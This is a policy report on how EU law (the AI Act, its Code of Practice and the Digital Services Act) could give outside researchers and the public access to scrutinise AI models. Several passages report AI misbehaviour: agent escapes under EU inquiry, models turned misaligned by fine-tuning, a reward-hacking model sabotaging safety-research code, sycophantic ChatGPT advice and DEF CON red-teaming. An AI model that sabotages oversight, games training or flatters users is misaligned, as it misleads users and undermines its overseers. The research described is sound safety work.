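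In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. The spokesperson's statement suggests that the Commission had not evaluated OpenAI or Anthropic under Article 92 by then, although nothing requires it to announce an evaluation. Before August, the Commission depended on what companies agreed to share. For example, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. The Commission can now require companies to give access, but it still has to show that it can use this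 power well.

The inquiries may also settle how early the Commission can use its power to evaluate models. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts testing before release beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission might have to wait until a model was on the market to evaluate it, even if the model had already attacked another company. The opposing argument is that Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 supports this view, at least for developers that already have a systemic-risk model on the market, but no court has yet ruled on it.

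### Deep access for a few people

In an evaluation by the Commission, the developer would not choose the testers or decide how much access and time they get. A small team with access to the model's weights could learn more about hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, than hundreds of researchers with ordinary accounts.

A small team is much less suited to finding risks that nobody has thought of. The Commission will probably appoint people to answer a particular question, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. An expert who notices that the same model gives worse medical advice in Portuguese than in English can tell the AI Office, but she cannot use her access for a separate study, or publish the result without permission. Other scientists may also be unable to check her work because the records stay confidential.

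The AI Office's capacity is another limit. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions. These staff also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and answer developers' questions. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considered the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can add technical skill, but the AI Office needs staff to choose their questions, supervise them and turn their findings into a legal case.

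With so few people, the AI Office needs to know where to look. Virkkunen acknowledged to ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Independent researchers could warn the AI Office of some problems it would otherwise miss, particularly in models already in use. Collecting these warnings through a formal channel for evidence, as Uuk proposed, would take few resources. The AI Office would still have to sort good reports from bad ones, but it could reduce that work by asking for the model version, test method and sample outputs with each submission.

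## What a legal right of access for researchers would look like

In all the routes so far, either the developer or the Commission decides which outsiders may examine a model. By contrast, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles researchers who study large online platforms to data on systemic risks, even if the company would rather not share it. Before the DSA, this research depended on platforms' voluntary programmes, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its FAQ on data access. Research on closed AI models still largely depends on voluntary programmes.

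Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers one right to data that anyone can see on the service and another to data that only the company holds.

### Public data

Under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts on a social network. They apply directly to the company, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. It supervises most of the large platforms because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. Both academics and researchers at non-profits can qualify, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more data than they need.

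A right to public data is useful even though anyone can read public posts. A study of how false claims spread may need millions of posts, and platforms can block the software that collects them.

### Internal data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and only a "vetted researcher" can get it. To qualify, a researcher must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
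- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate;
- use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, or how well the platform deals with them;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

She doesn't have to live in the EU, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, as long as she studies risks there.

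The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which is dated 1 July 2025. The Commission published it in the Official Journal on 9 October, and it took effect on 29 October. An application goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the platform's home country or in her own. Her own regulator can give only an initial assessment, and the platform's regulator makes the decision.
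2. If that regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is a formal demand for the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the changes. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation.
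5. The researcher gets the data, for instance through an API or in a secure computing environment. The regulator can end her access if she stops meeting the conditions.

A platform that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request. In Ireland the time limits for appealing are tight, according to Mondaq.

The platform also has to publish a catalogue of the data it holds and suggest how researchers could access it. Under the regulation (text on EUR-Lex), the regulator need not accept those suggestions. If it had to, a platform could approve a request in principle and then offer the data in a form nobody could use.

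Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial in a talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Applicants therefore have to guess what data a company records about its users and then prove that they need that data.

### Many applications and no data

*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official who said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data by 20 May 2026, but none had received any data. The official thought the process was improving. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any applications.

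DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was refused on 19 February 2026. The decision took about 80 working days, the limit in the delegated regulation. The application failed on five of the seven conditions, including proof of independence and of data security. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so lack of preparation is an unlikely explanation. The regulator may demand a lot of proof, or applicants may have been unable to tell how much it required.

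Even a successful application would be slow. If the regulator takes its full 80 working days and the platform then asks for changes, almost five months pass before any mediation begins. Applicants who want to compare several platforms must file a separate request for each.

Some of the delay comes from the authorities. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) describes a test of the system in 2024, before the delegated regulation existed, in which 27 requests across all the member states met repeated delays. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reports that Germany's regulator has since become responsible for more digital laws, but that the government plans no extra staff positions for its work on services and platforms.

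### Enforcing the right against X

The right to public data is older and has a better record, though researchers had to fight for it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, stress that this part of the decision concerned only public data. The access X offered was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

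X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests for data. It rejected researchers who could not prove beyond doubt that they would use the data solely to study systemic risk. The Commission compared this to asking someone to prove that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a German article on the decision. The Commission also said that taking more than two months over a request was an undue delay, and that eligible researchers may collect public data with their own software without asking first.

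On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. The organisation had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), some of whom worked on the claimant's side, say in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling confirms that researchers have a right they can enforce themselves, in the country where they are based. Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act* that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

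On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access in generous volumes, faster decisions and terms of service that allow eligible researchers to collect public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the promises will last and notes that few details are public. The right had applied since 2023, and it took about three years, a fine and a court order to obtain these promises from one company.

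### How far the right already reaches AI

Article 40 covers AI features that are part of a very large platform or search engine. In the week the new rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, asked for Google's internal data on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. It wanted to know how many people still click through to websites after reading them. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access. But Weller said twelve days later that regulators had approved nobody, which suggests that AlgorithmWatch had only applied.

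In January 2026 the Commission also began investigating X under the DSA over Grok, a chatbot available on the platform. The investigation doesn't give researchers any data, but if X must assess Grok's risks as part of its service, researchers have a good argument that they can request data about Grok too.

The most important case is ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties, including data access, apply from January 2027. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as answer from the model alone (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

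About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine are unsure whether the designation covers those conversations. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They also see an argument for wider coverage, because the DSA requires a company to assess "related systems" as well as the service itself. Researchers studying emotional dependence would need that wider coverage, since people who confide in a chatbot are mostly not searching the web.

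It is also unclear what counts as public data on ChatGPT. On X, a public post exists before a researcher asks for it, while ChatGPT writes each answer on request and most conversations are private. OpenAI could therefore argue that it has almost no public data. Researchers could respond that any answer an ordinary user can get is public, and that they may collect these answers automatically, as they may with posts. If regulators agreed, researchers could send ChatGPT thousands of test questions with much less fear of losing their accounts. The Code provides that protection only for evaluators the developer selects.

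Other AI assistants could also be designated. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises any service with a search function and many EU users to expect it. But designation depends on the number of users, not on what a model can do, so a model that could help with a cyberattack stays outside Article 40 of the Digital Services Act if it has only a million users.

### What platform data can and cannot show

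Data from a chatbot service would be most useful for revealing harms that affect a small share of users but many people in total. In the earlier example, a chatbot seriously worsened the mental health of one user in 10,000, and a study of 2,000 people would probably have missed it. In the records of a million users, a researcher could expect to find about 100 cases. If she found 150 among another million users after an update, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance, and she would have good reason to investigate the update.

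The researcher could not be sure that the chatbot had caused the harm. Records might show that someone talked about suicide, but not whether the conversation made things worse, and people who stopped using the service would disappear from the data. She would also need to know which version of the model each person had used, since a company can change it without changing the product's name.

The DSA also covers risks that a developer may leave out under the Code. Its list of systemic risks includes serious harm to mental well-being and negative effects on fundamental rights, whether or not they are specific to the most capable models. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google's 2026 risk assessment added the risk that people use AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and noted signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

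Usage data provides much less information about dangerous abilities. It shows what people asked and how the finished product answered with its filters on. If nobody has asked for a workable plan to attack a power grid, the records won't show whether the model could write one. They also cannot cover a model the company has never released, such as the internal model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

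A researcher might have more success asking for the company's own test results. Researchers wanted Article 40 to cover the experiments that platforms run on new features, and OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT affects lonely users would be similar. OpenAI could object that the results are trade secrets, but it would have to propose an alternative, and the regulator would decide. Article 40 does not clearly entitle a researcher to a model's weights or to a version without safeguards. The DSA requires companies to explain how their algorithms work, but only to regulators.

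The DSA right and the Code's access after release therefore suit different studies.

| | Internal data under the DSA | Testing after release under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the researcher | The regulator in the platform's home country | The developer |
| What she gets | Records the company already holds | Use of the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Who pays | The company supplies the data; she funds her study | The developer gives free access; she funds her study |
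| If the answer is no | She can apply again or challenge the regulator under national law | No appeal; she can write to the AI Office |
| Publishing | She must publish her results, while protecting confidential data | She may publish, normally after a delay of at most 30 business days |

The DSA is stronger on how researchers are selected, while the Code is stronger on what they can do with the model. Neither would let a researcher test a version of the model without safeguards if the developer had turned them down.

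### Compulsory audits

Some laws require companies to hire an auditor. Under the DSA, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and Illinois's SB 315 will make audits compulsory for AI developers from 2028. An auditor checks whether a company has met a set of obligations, while a researcher can ask whether the obligations overlook something. Audits can produce unwelcome findings. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They add that the DSA reports do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe. The DSA bars auditors from selling the company other services related to the audited matters for a year before and after the audit, and from taking fees that depend on the result. The Code's definition of independence has no comparable fixed rules. But the company still chooses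 its auditor, and independent researchers receive only the published report.

### Proposals for the AI Act

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not give researchers a right of access like the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The evidence channel that the Future of Life Institute proposed would make independent research more useful, and the wider safe harbour that researchers called for in 2024 would make it safer. Under either proposal, a researcher would still have no regulator to turn to if a developer refused access.

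Developers would probably resist such a right, as they resisted strict measures in the Code. They threatened to stay out of the Code, but a law would bind them if they sold in the EU. When the Commission was preparing the rules on internal data, platforms argued that their data was too sensitive to share and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Weller observed that the same platforms regularly sell such data. AI developers could make a better case, since they do not sell their best models without safeguards to the general public.

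The next chance to widen researchers' access may come through the DSA. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the law, including what services it covers and how it fits with other EU laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). Academics can respond until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November. Academics could ask the Commission to confirm that Article 40 covers all of ChatGPT, not just its search feature. This would take less time than amending the AI Act, but would help only with products that have enough users.

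### What would have to change for AI models

Platform data and AI models carry different security risks. A leaked database of private conversations would harm the people in it, perhaps severely, while a stranger could use a leaked model without safeguards to plan new attacks for years. Letting researchers test the model on the developer's servers would reduce the risk of the model leaking, as it does for evaluators chosen by the developer.

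The checks on researchers would also have to change. Article 40 applicants need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and recognised security standards, but these would do little to show whether someone can safely handle instructions for making a pathogen. For the most dangerous tests, a regulator would need to consider the researcher's experience with such material, who else in the laboratory could see the results and what the researcher planned to publish. It would need to ask far less about a study of biased career advice using the public version.

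Costs would also be distributed differently than when companies share data. Preparing a dataset takes a company's engineers some time, but the researcher can then analyse it on her own computers. Every test of a closed model uses the developer's computing power, and tests of agents can use a lot of it. A law could give each approved project a fixed allowance and let the researcher pay for anything beyond that. Without a limit, a few large projects could become expensive, which would give developers a reasonable objection to the whole scheme.

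These differences suggest several levels of access with different conditions. The rule on public data is the easiest to transfer. A similar rule would let anyone who meets basic conditions test the version of a model already on sale, and would bar the developer from closing their account for doing so. Test records and Model Reports resemble a platform's internal data, so a regulator could vet researchers and let them read these documents in a secure room. Access to versions without safeguards would need the strictest checks, and some requests should be refused.

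Developers should also have to publish a catalogue of their tests, listing each test's subject, date and model version but not its questions. Applicants would then know what to ask for and could see which risks the developer had not tested. The catalogue would need more detail than those the platforms have published so far.

The AI Office would be the natural body to decide on applications, since it already receives the Model Reports and knows the models. The DSA regulators received 50 requests in about seven months. If the AI Office received that many in a year and each took an official two weeks, the work would take 500 working days, or more than two full-time posts. An office with 40 people working on AI safety could manage that, but only if its investigations did not delay the requests. A deadline alone would not be enough, because the DSA regulators have one and had still not approved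 anyone by mid-September 2026.

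## Who else could help find new risks

A legal right of access would mainly help existing researchers. Many of the people who first run into a model's failures are customers, patients, teachers or office workers, and they know things about its use that a test team might never ask about. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognises that such people can help but commits developers to very little.

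### What the Code asks developers to do

In recital (e) of the Code, signatories recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society, academia and other groups in understanding a model's effects. Recitals guide how the Code is interpreted, but the commitments are in the measures, where participation appears only in lists of examples.

Under Measure 3.1, the developer gathers information about a risk from sources other than its own model. The eight example methods include expert interviews and participatory research with lay people, such as surveys and community consultations, but a developer can do web searches and literature reviews instead. For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 includes evaluations run by user communities and optional talks with affected groups.

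Measure 3.1 also concerns risks that the developer has already identified, but Measure 2.1 feeds the same information back into the list of candidate risks. A consultation could therefore add a new risk, but only if its questions are broad enough. For example, a developer that asks users how a chatbot has changed their week may hear about lost sleep or neglected friends, which it would probably miss if it asked only whether the model had tried to manipulate them.

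*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), a paper about a toolkit for AI development teams, distinguishes three degrees of participation. Consultation resembles the user research that most companies already do, inclusion gives everyone involved some influence over the product, and collaboration lets long-term partners shape its scope and purpose. Most of the Code's examples are closest to consultation, so a developer could interview 200 people about emotional dependence without changing anything in response.

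The human rights organisation WITNESS had wanted sociotechnical evaluation, which examines a model together with the people and institutions that use it, to be an integral part of risk assessment. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* contrasts this with an "optional commitment to consult", a phrase that fairly describes the two measures.

### The advisory forum

The AI Act also has an advisory forum. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) calls it the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society in guiding how the Act is applied. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, has a staff member on the forum. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to its *AI Advisory Forum* page.

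The advisory forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. ECNL counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. Academics also count as non-commercial, so this figure alone does not show that the Commission broke the rule. But developers are well represented. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI all have seats, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*.

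Under the European Commission's *Article 67* text, the forum meets at least twice a year and may prepare opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board. The article doesn't give members access to models or Model Reports, and it doesn't mention the forum preparing opinions on its own initiative. A member who hears about a new kind of harm can raise it at a meeting, but the forum may have to wait for a request before giving a formal opinion.

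The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and the first meeting took place on 19 June 2026. In April, more than 30 organisations and researchers complained about the delay in a letter to the AI Office, which Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They wrote that without the forum, groups often needed established networks and proximity to Brussels to contribute effectively, which shut out many of those working with the people most affected by AI. ECNL notes that the forum missed the July amendments to the Act and work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI.

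The advisory forum elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November. One is from CDT Europe, which had criticised the Code's drafts. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members discussed AI companions or AI agents as subjects on which the AI Office might want advice. Companions would be a useful choice, because developers can leave emotional dependence out of their assessments. If the forum wrote an opinion on companions and the AI Office passed it on, signatories would at least have to consider it.

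### A thousand participants and a few companies

The drafting of the Code shows that people can take part without having much influence. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and they could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model developers were also invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs. This followed from the Act, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out gives developers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one.

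Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used interviews and lobbying documents to investigate the process behind the EU AI Code of Practice. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Other participants could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Nemitz and Oueslati objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

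This is better evidence of unequal access than of what the access achieved. Critics of the drafts also got some of what they wanted. In March 2025, the letter *Civil society's urgent warning* complained that the third draft had replaced the "investigation and discovery" of risks with optional selection by developers. The final Code dropped the optional list. The letter may have helped, but members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, and who had more political weight, had made similar objections. One of them, Brando Benifei, said the Parliament's side had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

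Some of the imbalance would have existed even without lobbying. Giving each of 1,000 participants five minutes to speak would take 83 hours, so the chairs could only have had real conversations with a few. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands to be barriers. The think tank wants the AI Office to publish a report on the lessons, including how to avoid overcrowded consultations and which meetings should be open.

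### Why more people might find more

People with different training and experience tend to notice different failures. Suppose each team that tests a model has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. If n teams work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1, one team has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while ten teams have a 65% chance.

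The formula assumes that teams find flaws independently, but testers often went to the same universities, read the same papers and use the same tools. Suppose these shared methods can detect only half of all flaws. If each team has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in that half and no chance of finding the rest, its average is still 10%.

| Number of teams | Chance of finding the flaw if teams are independent | Chance if all teams share the same blind spot |
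|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

The last column never rises above 50%, however many similar teams join. An eleventh team of the same kind would add about one percentage point, while a team with a 20% chance of finding the flaws that everyone else misses would add ten. Even a much less skilled team, with a 5% chance of finding those flaws, would add 2.5 points. Adding a tester who finds different kinds of flaws can therefore reveal more unknown risks than adding another good tester who is similar to the rest.

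People affected by a system also know how it is used in practice. A test team can measure how often a model makes mistakes when it summarises medical notes, but a nurse knows which mistakes a tired colleague would overlook. Someone who relies on a benefits office knows what happens when a chatbot gives the wrong deadline, and the consequences may be far worse than one would expect from the small error rate.

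Fairness is also an argument for wider participation, even if the new participants found no new risks. Under the Code, the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, yet much of the harm would fall on people who have never used its product. It is reasonable for them to have a say in what counts as acceptable. Although an elected parliament passed the AI Act, the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so elected representatives have not decided this question for them.

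Even if the fairness argument justifies a consultation, the people who volunteer for one usually have more time and stronger views than everyone else, and a few hundred of them cannot represent the EU's population.

### Bad code and a broader change in behaviour

Researchers outside the large developers made a surprising recent finding about model behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Truthful AI, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice.

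It gave such answers about 20% of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a security class. That model behaved normally, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

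Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the real ones as very surprising. The team needed no special access for the experiment because OpenAI sold fine-tuning to its customers. The team also found the effect in open-weight models.

Later work explained part of the effect and found it in more realistic conditions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, including models as small as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that was associated with a "toxic persona". They could make the effect stronger or weaker by adjusting this pattern, and training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

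In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training programme also began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training. Outsiders had already found the risk, but without access to the training tasks, they could not easily have tested whether Anthropic's own methods could produce it.

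### How users noticed a flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following week, OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the model because the measurements were good, a decision it later called wrong.

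Users were therefore not the first to notice, but their complaints were the first to lead to a change. The company had given more weight to scores than to descriptions, though people often first report a new risk by describing it. More testers would not have helped if the company had dismissed their impressions too.

Press reports that year described users who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In October OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these signs, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are difficult to detect. Outsiders could describe individual cases, but only OpenAI had the data to estimate how many there were.

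### What participants found that standard tests miss

Even a small group can help find new risks. For the 2023 paper *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues at Google and several universities held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot and discussed its answers. The participants rarely found the answers openly offensive, but they recognised stereotypes they knew from their own lives, such as disabled people who exist to inspire others or who need an able-bodied person to rescue them. A standard test for toxic language would have missed most of these problems.

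Such a study cannot establish how common a problem is, because 56 volunteers are not a representative sample and they chose what to ask. But it can give experts something to measure. Once participants have described the "inspirational" stereotype, a test team can write hundreds of questions and count how often it appears in the answers.

Public red-teaming involves far more people but often gives them less freedom. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested eight language models and produced more than 17,000 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes and chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make false claims about politics.

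Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, reported that some of the most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary requests, such as asking for a story. It also warned that people could produce misinformation by accident when they gave a model incorrect background information. A filter that looks only for suspicious wording would miss both. But the organisers wrote the challenges themselves, so the event was better at finding new ways to cause known harms than at finding new kinds of harm. The smaller disability study was more open to unexpected findings.

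### What experts have said about outside scrutiny

Before the Code existed, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risk in four areas: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Depending on the area, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be.

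The list also included research access for vetted outsiders, with legal and technical safe harbours, and deeper access to let them fine-tune or inspect a model. Neither was among the eight measures the study recommended as priorities. One reason may be that the experts were asked what would reduce risks, while research access mainly helps people discover them. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible, so feasibility probably doesn't explain the omission.

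Only six of the experts, about 8%, worked in industry, which the researchers acknowledge was too few. The researchers also asked the experts to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and supervised by competent regulators. This assumption favors outside audits, since in practice evaluators have often had a week or less and depended on the developer for access. The researchers chose the experts for their publications and professional standing, so the survey does not show what the people affected by these risks would have wanted.

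More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is limited. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, to study the future of European AI policy. The experts largely disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, with an average agreement score of 1.95 and a median of 2. Judging by the response totals, only 18 or 19 people answered other questions in the same round.

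In November 2026, three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. However, verification would mainly involve specialists and do little to bring in users or affected communities.

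### Costs and risks of wider participation

A consultation that changes nothing can be worse than none, because the company can cite it as evidence of public support. Publishing what participants said and how the company responded would make this harder. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, recommends that auditors check whether a company adequately sought and used the views of workers, consumers and communities. The Code could similarly require the Model Report to state whom the developer consulted, which risks they raised, and why the developer rejected any of those risks. The AI Office could then see some omissions that it currently has to notice for itself.

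Participation also takes time, and companies can pay their staff to attend while small organisations often cannot. If each of the 1,000 participants in the Code's drafting had spent six working days on it, the total would be about 27 years of full-time work. The signatories of the April letter mention their uncertain funding and ask for predictable timetables so they can plan. Companies should pay people who test products for them, particularly if the work involves reading disturbing material. Payment can make testers dependent on the company, as it can with professional evaluators, but a fixed fee paid whatever they find reduces this problem.

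Many reports will be mistaken, trivial or duplicates. Suppose a public exercise produces 1,000 reports, of which 20 describe real and new problems. At half an hour per report, checking them all would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each useful finding. A company with billions in revenue can staff that work more easily than the AI Office, which has a small safety team. Simple forms, automatic grouping of duplicates and trained volunteers would reduce the work, though the grouping software might discard the unusual report that matters most.

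Spreading harmful information is more dangerous for some subjects than for others. If 2,000 people try to get instructions for a pathogen from a model, those who succeed will have them, and some may share the method before the developer can repair the filter. This is a good reason to keep such tests closed, but not to exclude the public from research on loneliness or biased advice, where a published example is unlikely to help anyone cause serious harm.

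### Matching people to tasks

Open participation is most useful for noticing and describing problems, while experts are often better at measuring them, finding causes and handling dangerous material.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describing harm in daily life | Users and affected communities | They see effects that a short test cannot reproduce |
| Finding stereotypes or mistakes in many languages | Open groups with varied backgrounds | No single team has the necessary knowledge |
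| Finding new ways round ordinary filters | Large public exercises, with rules on disclosure | Many people trying different ideas find more |
| Judging how much risk is acceptable | Affected people together with experts | The decision involves values as well as probabilities |
| Measuring how often a problem occurs | Researchers with suitable data | They need proper samples and statistics |
| Testing for biological weapons or serious cyberattacks | Vetted experts | A successful test can produce dangerous information |
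| Inspecting a model's internals | Vetted technical teams | The work needs rare skills and access that could enable theft |

Some projects need both groups. A community organisation could collect accounts of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, and a university team could turn the most common patterns into a test. The developer could then run the test on each new version of the model, and the community organisation could judge whether the results matched what its members were experiencing. This would cost much less than giving everyone access to the model's internals, and the organisation would not need to know how the model works.

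When the subject is dangerous, vetted experts can also draw on lay knowledge without sharing the dangerous details. For instance, laboratory technicians could explain, without seeing a model's answers, which steps of a procedure beginners usually get wrong. The experts could then judge whether the model's help would make a difference.
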